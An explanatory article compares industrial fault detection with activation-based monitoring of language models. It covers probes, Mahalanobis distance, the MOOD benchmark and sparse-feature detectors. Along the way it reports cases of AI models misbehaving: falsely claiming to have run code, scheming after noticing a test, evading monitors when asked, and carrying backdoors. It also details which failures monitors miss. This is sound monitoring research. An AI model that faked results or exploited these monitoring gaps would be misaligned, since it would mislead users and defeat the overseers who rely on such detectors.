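# Industrial fault detection and the monitoring of many behaviors in AI models

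## What a plant operator and an AI developer each have to monitor

Fault detection is the branch of control engineering that deals with noticing when a machine or process has gone wrong and identifying the fault. Chemical plants, refineries and power stations depend on it because they have far more instruments than their staff can watch. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now face a similar task. They want to know when a model deceives a user, helps with a weapon or works around a security check, among dozens of other behaviors. One way to find out is to read the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers have tried several industrial methods on AI models one at a time, but nobody appears to have tested the whole practice on one. Many of the lessons from industry are therefore still inferences.

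### The control room

In the control room of a chemical plant, a few operators monitor readings from thousands of sensors that measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. Automatic controllers make most of the adjustments. Each one compares a reading with a target and opens a valve or turns down a heater to close the gap. The operators mostly step in only when an alarm indicates that something needs a response. Each alarm takes them minutes to handle, and in an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

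A fault is an unpermitted departure from acceptable operation. A stuck valve is a fault, and so is a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high. A planned cut in production is not a fault, even though it changes many of the same readings.

Take a straight-walled tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. One meter measures the liquid flowing in, another measures the liquid flowing out, and a sensor measures the level. Liquid does not vanish, so the three readings have to fit together:

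change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

Suppose the meters show 20 cubic metres an hour coming in and 25 going out. The tank is losing 5 cubic metres an hour, so its level should drop by half a metre every hour. An hour ago the level sensor read 3.0 metres. It should now read 2.5, but it still reads 3.0.

The residual, here 0.5 metres, is the difference between a measurement and the value expected in fault-free operation. Even in a healthy tank it is rarely zero, because meters are slightly off and the surface ripples. If the residual normally stays within 5 centimetres, the engineers might set the alarm threshold at 10 centimetres, and the alarm would then sound 12 minutes after the sensor stuck. A simple low-level alarm set to sound at 1 metre would never go off, because the sensor would still read 3.0 metres while the tank ran dry in six hours. A controller fed by the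 same sensor would not correct the level either, because the reading would be exactly on target and the controller would leave the valves as they were.

So far the residual has only shown that something is wrong, which is fault detection. *Fault Detection and Isolation*, an introductory monograph for control engineers, distinguishes this from fault isolation, which means deciding which fault it is and where it lies. A residual of 0.5 metres could come from a stuck level sensor, an outflow meter that reads too high, or an inflow meter that reads too low. It does not fit a leak, which would leave the level lower than expected. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would help, because the pressure there depends on the depth of the liquid. If the gauge indicates a depth of 2.5 metres, the level sensor is at fault. If it indicates 3.0 metres, the level sensor is right and one of the flow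 meters is wrong, though the gauge cannot show which.

### Activations and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, has 80 layers and passes on 8,192 numbers per token at each of them, or more than 650,000 readings per token. Researchers usually take these readings from the residual stream, the running list to which each layer adds its results. The residual stream is unrelated to the residual in the tank.

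A property such as deception, if the activations carry it at all, tends to be spread over many of these numbers, so no single one is a deception gauge. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect the property from the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, traces the technique to Alain and Bengio in 2016, who used it to find out what information a network holds and where. Researchers later turned probes into safety monitors.

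The simplest and most studied kind is the linear probe, which *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, defines as a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. Its score is

score = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The expression w·x means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. With three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the probe raises an alarm.

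To fit the weights, a developer collects texts labelled by whether they show the behavior, runs the model on them, and saves the activations. Logistic regression then adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, until texts that show the behavior score high and the others score low.

A conversation has many tokens, so the developer also has to decide which ones to read. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations where the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. High stakes are not a fault, but probes for them work the same way as probes for faults. Probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly in the tests. The best designs combined all the tokens, which makes sense if the stakes become clear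 only from the whole conversation.

### Measuring how well a detector works

A probe, like the residual with its threshold, is a detector, meaning a rule that turns measurements into a score. At any threshold, its false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that raise an alarm, and its recall is the share of real faults that do. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

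Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and most use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random fault-free one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose three faulty conversations score 9, 6 and 5, and five fault-free ones score 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The faulty conversation scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of a faulty and a fault-free conversation, so the AUROC is 0.87. But avoiding all false alarms requires a threshold above 7, which catches only one of the three faults.

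On the data McKenzie and colleagues used to choose among designs, their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95. On the test data, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor they tested for comparison caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that probes could work as a first filter if whatever they flag is then examined more closely.

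### How many behaviors a developer tests for

An AI developer has many faults to watch for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, illustrates this. A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results for a model, and this one was published on September 1. Its central test is an automated behavioral audit. An AI model acts as the investigator. It puts the model under test into simulated situations, writes the user's messages, makes up tool results, and can rewind and try again. The investigator runs about 4,100 of these sessions, drawn from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A separate model, the judge, then scores the transcripts.

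The scores cover 60 dimensions. Twenty concern misuse and broad misalignment, including fraud, biological weapons and election tampering. Eight concern misleading users, for example by claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Ten cover actions the model takes on its own initiative, such as skipping a step that needs human approval. About fifty of the 60 dimensions are faults, with a fair amount of overlap between them, and the others are traits such as warmth and creative mastery.

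The judge scores every transcript on every dimension that could apply, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content and one for political propaganda. This produces up to 246,000 scores for one model. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of scenarios, and it uses them mainly to compare models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor on November 9. The successor's card, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through part by part, again includes an automated behavioral audit.

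These audits examine what the model wrote, not its activations. The panel of 60 probes is a proposal, and the September card doesn't show Anthropic using anything like it. The card does report that Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that converts an activation into a description in words, on transcripts its monitoring had already flagged. The results suggest what the text alone can miss. In one transcript, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the new version "wins decisively", although the model had no way of running anything. The tool's descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". An attentive judge could have caught that from the transcript. In a long emotional-support conversation, the descriptions pointed to a graded exercise although nobody had mentioned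 grading, which would have been harder to catch from the text.

Real faults can also be very rare, which makes the false-alarm rate more important. When Anthropic monitored its internal traffic, it found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that upper limit, a million completions would contain 100 faults. A detector with a recall of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

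### Why activations are cheap to read

A plant operator has to buy, install and wire every sensor. A language model already computes its activations to produce an answer, so McKenzie and colleagues count them as available without extra computation. The only addition is the probe's own arithmetic. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while running the model takes roughly 70 billion, so a thousand such probes would add about 0.01%. A second language model used as a monitor has to process the whole text again, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need six orders of magnitude less computation.

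Large-scale monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it had added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

A finished monitoring system needs more than probes that take little computation. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that most software for reading activations was built for offline research and does not run inside the systems that serve a model to the public. Those systems process many users' requests together in one batch, so the software has to work out which row of numbers belongs to which user and token. Khatri's own library does this, and it can run a probe either before the next token appears, when it can still stop the answer, or alongside the model, when it causes no delay. Even with that problem solved, somebody has to find labelled examples for each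 behavior, set each threshold and look at the alarms. Each additional probe adds to this work, though it adds little computation.

### The two tasks side by side

| | Chemical plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Temperatures, pressures, flows and levels from thousands of sensors | Hundreds of thousands of activations per token, plus the text itself |
| Normal operation | A limited set of planned states, such as start-up or full production | Any acceptable answer to whatever users ask |
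| Faults | Stuck sensors, leaks, worn pumps | Deceiving a user, false claims of finished work, bypassing an approval step |
| Operator | Control-room staff on shift | Human reviewers, often with another model sorting the cases first |
| Response to an alarm | Switch to spare equipment, go to a safe mode, shut down | Block the answer, pass the conversation to another model, investigate |
| Maintenance | Recalibrate sensors, replace parts, update the baseline | Recheck or retrain probes after a model update |

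The match is closest for the operator. In both settings, people with limited time depend on detectors to choose what to look at, and too many false alarms waste that time whatever the detectors measure. The match is much looser in the rows above, for four reasons.

The tank's mass balance gives an expected level and therefore a residual, but no physical law predicts what a model's activations should be. A developer would need the activations of a model that behaves acceptably for comparison. Comparing the model with an exact copy would not help, because the copy has the same weights and produces the same unwanted behavior, so their activations are identical even when the model is lying. Developers also have no theory of where to put the sensor. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied one probe recipe, reading the last token of the prompt, to six models. In five of them, the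 probe separated the two kinds of prompt best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it worked only in the first few layers and was close to guessing in the rest.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because many plants also lack a good set of equations. According to *Fault Detection and Isolation*, methods that learn from data now predominate wherever engineers have no accurate model of the process. These are the industrial methods that might also work for AI models.

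Examples of faults are often synthetic. Plants also have few recordings of serious accidents, but they have maintenance records and physics-based simulations. A developer who wants examples of a model behaving badly often has to write them or ask another model to. The probe just described was trained on 16 pairs of prompts, each giving the same task once as real use and once as a test. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write their training conversations. Their first attempt relied too heavily on particular words to signal high or low stakes. A probe trained on it might have learned little beyond the vocabulary, so they changed the procedure and filtered out conversations that a simple word count could classify. The resulting probes worked on conversations from other sources, but adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved them significantly,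 which shows that the synthetic examples had left something out.

Normal use of a model varies far more than normal operation of a plant. A refinery may have a handful of feedstocks and production rates, and its engineers can record all of them. A general-purpose model gets contracts, recipes, homework, poems and broken code in dozens of languages, and the next request may be perfectly normal yet resemble nothing in the records. Anthropic wrote roughly 2,100 scenarios for its audit and still lists thin coverage of very long tasks, of several models working together, and of languages other than English. An unusual reading is therefore a reasonable ground for suspicion in a plant, but in a language model it may only mean that someone has asked about an unfamiliar subject.

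Finally, a language model may respond to being monitored, which a pump does not. It can pick up signs that it is being tested and may change its behavior as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that 43% of its audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high is supposed to mean that the awareness affected a real choice, but cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate the direction or size of the effect. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to. Neither result shows a model altering its activations to get past a probe, but an AI developer, unlike a plant engineer, has reason to consider that possibility.

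## Detecting any departure from normal operation

A plant could give each of its thousands of sensors an upper and a lower limit and sound an alarm when a reading crosses one. These limits are easy to set, but they miss the many faults that disturb only the relations between readings, such as the tank's stuck level sensor. Without a mass balance, engineers can estimate these relations from records of fault-free operation and raise an alarm when new readings do not fit. This method needs no examples of faults, unlike a detector for one known fault. Researchers have tried the same approach on language models, where it has worked for some kinds of misbehavior and hardly at all for others.

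### One model in place of thousands of limits

The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, traces its use in plant monitoring to the early 1990s. Engineers first standardize each measurement by subtracting its fault-free mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a value of 2 means two standard deviations above normal. PCA then finds the direction along which the standardized readings vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many directions as sensors. Because the sensor readings in a plant largely move together, the first few directions account for most of the variation. For a simulated plant with 52 variables, *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) kept 12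 directions.

Call the directions p₁, p₂ and so on, each of length 1. A reading x has the score tᵢ = pᵢ·x in direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of that score in fault-free operation. Engineers who keep a directions compute two numbers from every new reading:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

Q = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … over all sensors, where x̂ = t₁p₁ + … + tₐpₐ

Hotelling's T² measures how far the reading lies from the centre within the retained directions, relative to the normal variation in each. The model also reconstructs the reading from the retained scores alone, giving the list x̂. Q, the squared prediction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the reading and x̂. Q corresponds to the tank's residual, except that the expected values come from past data instead of a physical law.

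Suppose the two measurements are the flow through a pump and the power its motor draws. Both are standardized, and their correlation is 0.9. A reading of (2, −2) means a high flow with a low power draw, which is odd, yet it passes a limit of 3 on each sensor. PCA finds one direction in which both values rise together, with variance 1.9, and one in which they move apart, with variance 0.1. The reading scores 0 in the first and 2√2 in the second, so with both directions kept

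T² = 0/1.9 + 8/0.1 = 80

If the readings follow a normal distribution, 99% of fault-free ones have a T² below 9.2. The reading (2, 2) is just as far from the mean on each sensor, but its T² is only 8/1.9 = 4.2. If the engineers keep just the first direction, T² no longer catches (2, −2), and Q has to:

| Reading | T², both directions (99% limit 9.2) | T², one direction (99% limit 6.6) | Q (99% limit 0.66) |
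|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 16.8 | 16.8 | 0 |

A high T² therefore means that the plant has moved unusually far in a direction in which it normally varies, and a high Q means that a relation between sensors no longer holds. Engineers seldom keep every direction. With many sensors, some directions hardly vary in the fault-free record, and dividing by a tiny, badly estimated variance lets measurement noise trigger false alarms.

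The limits can come from theory, as here, or from the fault-free record if it is long enough. Chen, Chen and Lei (2026), in *A warping function-based control chart for detecting distributional changes in damage-sensitive features*, point out that T² is designed primarily to detect shifts in the mean. A change in the shape of the readings' distribution can go undetected if the mean and variance stay the same.

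### The Tennessee Eastman process

Researchers can't repeatedly break a working refinery to test a fault detector, so most tests use a simulated plant. Downs and Vogel's *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993) introduced the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a plant in which gases react to form two liquid products. The modeled plant has a reactor, a separator and a recycle loop, with 12 valves and 41 measurements. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023) describes it as the field's standard test for nearly three decades.

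The usual data sets record the 41 measurements and 11 valve settings every three minutes and include about 20 faults. Some are abrupt, such as the loss of a feed or a jump in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Others are random variations or sticking valves, and several have no published cause. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) used a version in which detectors train on 500 normal samples and each test record has 160 normal samples followed by 800 with a fault.

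PCA does reasonably well on this plant. *Explainability* (2021) gives average detection rates of 62% for T² and 75% for Q with 15 directions kept. Newer methods often do better. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, compared five methods that train only on normal data. Their figures are accuracies, meaning the percentage of samples, normal or faulty, that a method classified correctly:

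| Fault | Single-sensor limits | Multi-scale PCA | Autoencoder | Regression ensemble | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: reactor cooling water temperature | 87.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 98.5 |
| 5: condenser cooling water temperature | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| 10: C feed temperature | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| 13: reaction kinetics | 82.5 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| 19: unknown | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 22.8 |

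The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the readings, and the LSTM is a neural network that predicts the next readings from recent ones. The regression ensemble, which is simpler than either, predicts each sensor's reading from all the others and raises an alarm when the combined errors grow too large.

Limits of three standard deviations on each sensor were more accurate than PCA on all 17 faults in the comparison. This is weak evidence against a joint model, because accuracy does not separate missed faults from false alarms. If the records have the usual split, a detector that always raised an alarm would score 83%, and one that never did would score 17%. PCA's 8.9% on fault 19 would then be lower than either, which suggests a poor setup more than a flaw in the method.

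Both *Explainability* and Ammar Khodja and colleagues leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, as many studies do, so the published averages look better than they should. Faults 3 and 9 are a step and a random variation in the temperature of one feed, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. In *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection*, PCA missed 94% of the faulty samples for fault 15, and three more elaborate methods missed between 94% and 96%. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) gives the usual explanation, that these faults cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. This is probably because automatic controllers can compensate for some disturbances so well that the process hardly changes. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes that PCA can detect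 the three faults if it adds up small deviations over time, but only long after they begin.

Even an easy fault can be missed when enough healthy sensors are monitored with it. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes a test that monitored ten copies of the plant together and introduced each fault into only one of them. PCA detected none of the faults, not even fault 4, while methods that allow for curved relations between sensors detected some. A small change can be even easier to miss in a language model, which has thousands of activations per layer.

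Results from the simulator also tend to be too good. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) calls the simulator's data "considerably better behaved" than data from real processes. Blakely ran 11 detectors on the simulator and on a real liquid-sodium test loop, with the same kinds of simulated cyberattack on both. The alarm threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

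For each attack, Blakely reports the best detector from each family. The classical family, which includes T² and PCA, caught essentially every disturbed sample in six of seven attacks on the simulator and in five of the same seven on the real loop. The neural networks did much worse on the real loop, where their best result on a slow sensor drift was 10%, down from 100% on the simulator. No detector on either system caught an attack that replayed old readings in place of live ones, because the replayed readings were normal, only out of date.

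### Mahalanobis distance and mechanistic anomaly detection

To carry T² over to a language model, a developer replaces the sensors with the activations at one layer, and the fault-free record with activations from acceptable conversations. AI researchers usually start from the version that keeps every direction and take its square root, which is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

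Here μ is the mean of the fault-free activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of activations varies together. For the pump reading (2, −2), D² is 80, as before. Σ is hard to estimate for a language model. One layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than activations the estimate has no inverse. Researchers therefore need either a great many examples or a simplified Σ.

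A large distance shows that the activations are unusual, but not why. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, proposed a more ambitious idea called mechanistic anomaly detection. It aims to detect when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains the idea with a problem that plant engineers would recognize, faked sensor readings. Suppose an AI system chooses its actions by predicting what the sensors will show afterwards. If faking the readings is easier than doing the job, the system may choose to fake them, and the predicted readings will look just as good. Honest readings agree with one another because they all reflect the same world, while faked readings agree because someone designed them to be consistent. ARC hopes that these two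 explanations correspond to different computations inside the model, and that a detector could tell them apart.

The hope may fail, and ARC's best illustration comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a, computing aⁿ, and dividing by n. If the remainder is a, the number passes. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so does 561, which is not prime because it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all happen to divide 560. Primes and 561 therefore pass the test for quite different reasons.

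Better tests separate the two cases, but mathematicians did not have them until the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. A model could likewise contain something like the Fermat test while nobody knows a better test. ARC has not found a pair of clearly distinct mechanisms known to be impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, the essay's author guesses only a 20% chance that a precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out faked sensors.

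Experiments have so far used statistics such as the Mahalanobis distance as a stand-in for "mechanism". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained two small models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. They trained anomaly detectors only on easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested whether the detectors could tell Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

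EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, had averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the test, but a detector could get that result just by reacting to a character's name. Johnston and his co-authors therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. The Mahalanobis distance then averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B.

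Detector performance varied widely between tasks. The best detectors separated the two characters perfectly on addition in both models. The average detector was close to guessing in both models when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. On questions about city populations, detectors averaged 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, even though Llama had learned to behave differently for the two characters.

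Trying more detectors helped little. The Mahalanobis distance and another outlier score did well and badly in the same places (correlation 0.97). Access to a batch of unlabelled test cases raised the best average to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This approach could be useful for searching past records, but not for catching a new fault the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be adequate when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better tests.

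### The MOOD benchmark

Alice and Bob are artificial, and a developer would rather know whether a detector can catch realistic misbehavior that nobody foresaw. This is hard to test on existing safety classifiers because they have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new one. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on a deliberately restricted set. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

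The restricted set has 85,164 conversations, each labeled safe or unsafe. It leaves out seven kinds of failure, which appear only in the tests. As a check, a language model searched samples of the training data for the excluded behaviors. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were wrong.

Feng and colleagues then added two novelty detectors to the classifier. One is the Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the last token. These are the activations of the classifier as it reads the conversation, not those of the model that wrote the answer. The other is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The combined score is

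S = classifier score + λ × novelty score

The weight λ is the largest that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the unseen failures play no part in choosing it. The alarm threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The recall figures below, in percent, are for classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Unsafe conversations | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both novelty detectors |
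|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Claiming that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming after noticing a test | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

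Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but their average includes the familiar kinds as an eighth test set. For the seven unseen kinds alone, the figures in the table give a rise from 31% to 39%. The gain also depends on the false-alarm rate a developer accepts. Adding both detectors raises the eight-set average by about six points at a 2% false-alarm rate, but by less than two points at 0.5%. This matters because real faults are so rare that developers need strict thresholds.

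Adding novelty detection to a small classifier still compares well with using a larger one. A 1.5-billion-parameter classifier averaged 36.7% with both novelty detectors, while a 32-billion-parameter classifier from the same family averaged 36.0% alone. An ensemble of five classifiers did no better than one, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Training on more kinds of failure did not reliably help either. When Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the unseen failures and tested them on the seventh, detection clearly improved for scheming and hidden tool use but changed little for most of the others.

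Three of the seven failures still went almost undetected. In the training data, tool calls always succeed and carry the label "safe", so the classifier treats an invented success as safe too. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so the few tokens that contain the lie barely change it. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations, the familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and some of the unseen failures fell on the same line. A classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe may discard other differences, and a distance computed afterwards cannot recover them. Engineers lose the pump's (2, −2) in the same way when they keep one direction and do not compute Q.

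### Comparing layers and sparse features

Two other methods from 2026 read the activations of the monitored model itself. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how much the activations change from one layer to the next. At the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, their detector computes for each layer ℓ

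δ = (activations at layer ℓ + 1) − (activations at layer ℓ)

s = length of (δ − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in δ on clean examples. This gives one score per layer, and a Mahalanobis distance then combines the scores. With only 200 clean examples, the method can estimate how 32 layer scores vary together, but not how 4,096 activations do, so within a layer it treats every number separately. The cost is that (2, −2) and (2, 2) would get the same score.

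Min and colleagues tested the detector against jailbreaks, hidden instructions and backdoors. It caught between 92% and 100% of one well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, and between 62% and 100% of two other families. It caught every plain-language instruction hidden in an email or a coding question, but on one model it caught only 43% of the malicious code hidden in coding questions. A backdoor is a trigger planted during training that makes the model misbehave. With the detector in place, backdoors succeeded less than 1% of the time on two of the four models. On Llama-3-8B they succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, or 9.4% including a model that misbehaved even without its trigger.

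The false-alarm rate in the backdoor tests was between 12% and 16%, which would mean at least 120,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The method needs no examples of attacks and adds almost no computation, but few developers could let it block answers on its own with that many false alarms.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of dimensions differently. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. A typical autoencoder converts 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for any one text. Similar texts tend to activate the same features, so the method sorts about 206,000 safe examples into clusters and compares each new text with the nearest cluster.

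One version measures the distance from the centre of the cluster, using only the features that are active most often. The other reconstructs the activations from a small set of features chosen for that cluster and measures the error. These measures resemble T² and Q respectively, but use many local models of normal operation instead of one.

On the five larger models in the study, the two sparse versions averaged AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, against 0.893 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. A linear probe trained on examples of the harmful content reached at least 0.97 on each model. The probe's lead was larger at a fixed threshold. On Llama-3-8B, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe caught 91% of the unsafe cases, the better sparse version 46%, and the Mahalanobis distance 41%.

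### Unusual is not the same as harmful

All these detectors measure unfamiliarity, and most unfamiliar requests to a language model are harmless. Feng and colleagues tested the detectors on 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which was missing from the detectors' training data. The classifier alone flagged none of them, and the classifier with perplexity flagged 10.9%. The classifier with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%, so a deployed monitor of that kind would flag almost every Swahili speaker.

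The researchers reply that developers can check such alarms and add the harmless cases to the fault-free examples. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the false alarm rate to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. That is a large improvement for very little work, but 7.6% is still more than seven times the rate the threshold allows for familiar conversations. The result also covers only one language, which the researchers had chosen in advance. In real use, a developer would first have to notice that one group of users was getting most of the alarms, then read enough of their conversations to be sure they were harmless. Each new language, file format or profession might need the same treatment.

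Another option in MOOD avoids most of the problem. Feng and colleagues asked a language model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and used its uncertainty as the novelty score. Combined with the classifier, this score raised average recall only to 41.2%, but it flagged just 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem in English. When they added two collections of harmless text that the detector had not seen, the AUROC of their simpler version fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. A value below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate unsafe text as less suspicious than the harmless text. They brought the AUROC back above 0.96 by adjusting the scores cluster by cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe text and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. But the labelled samples came from the same collections as the test, so the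 result is little evidence of how well the adjustment would work on the next unfamiliar subject. The adjustment also requires examples of harmful text, and the method was meant to work without them.

A detector of unusual inputs can also miss harmful requests that are ordinary in form. Min and colleagues tested their detector on 100 plainly worded harmful requests with no jailbreak. It flagged 92% of them on Qwen2.5-14B but only 27% on Llama-3-8B, where it evidently responded more to the strange wording of jailbreaks than to the harm. Retraining on more harmless text would not fix this, because the detector already classifies the missed requests as normal.

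## Building a separate detector for each known fault

When engineers know about a fault in advance, they can build a detector just for that fault. An alarm from that detector identifies the fault, which a high T² or Q does not. Some of these detectors rely on a simulation of the plant, and others learn from records of past faults. AI developers have no such simulation of a language model, so their probes resemble the detectors that learn from records. Studies from autumn 2026 suggest that running 1,000 probes at once takes little extra computation. Most of the effort goes into finding good examples of each behavior.

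### Banks of observers

An observer is a simulation that runs alongside the plant. It receives the same control commands as the plant, predicts the sensor readings, and corrects its estimate whenever a reading differs from the prediction. This difference is called the residual. *Improved sensor fault detection, isolation, and mitigation using multiple observers approach* (Wang, Anand and colleagues, 2017) explains that one observer is enough to detect a fault, but isolating it usually takes a bank of them. In a scheme Clark proposed in 1978, each observer uses a single sensor, while in another common scheme each uses every sensor except one.

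The tank with the stuck level sensor shows how leaving out one source works. The level sensor still reads 3.0 metres, while the pressure gauge and the flow meters both indicate a depth of 2.5. Three simple checks each ignore one source and compare the other two:

| Ignored source | Depths compared (metres) | Residual (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | 2.5 (gauge) and 2.5 (flow meters) | 0 |
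| Pressure gauge | 3.0 (level sensor) and 2.5 (flow meters) | 0.5 |
| Flow meters | 3.0 (level sensor) and 2.5 (gauge) | 0.5 |

If only the check that ignores the level sensor has no residual, the level sensor is at fault. The bank of filters in *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) works the same way. Each filter responds to every fault except one, so the one filter that doesn't respond shows which fault occurred.

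This reasoning can fail if two faults occur together. Suppose the pressure gauge has also stuck, at a value equivalent to 3.0 metres. The quiet check is now the one that ignores the flow meters, so an engineer would blame the only instruments that still work. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that only one sensor is faulty at a time. An ordinary observer can also leave out a sensor only if the remaining sensors can determine the state of the system. When they cannot, Wang and colleagues use simulations that run for a while without sensor corrections, which works only if the system is stable enough that small errors do not grow.

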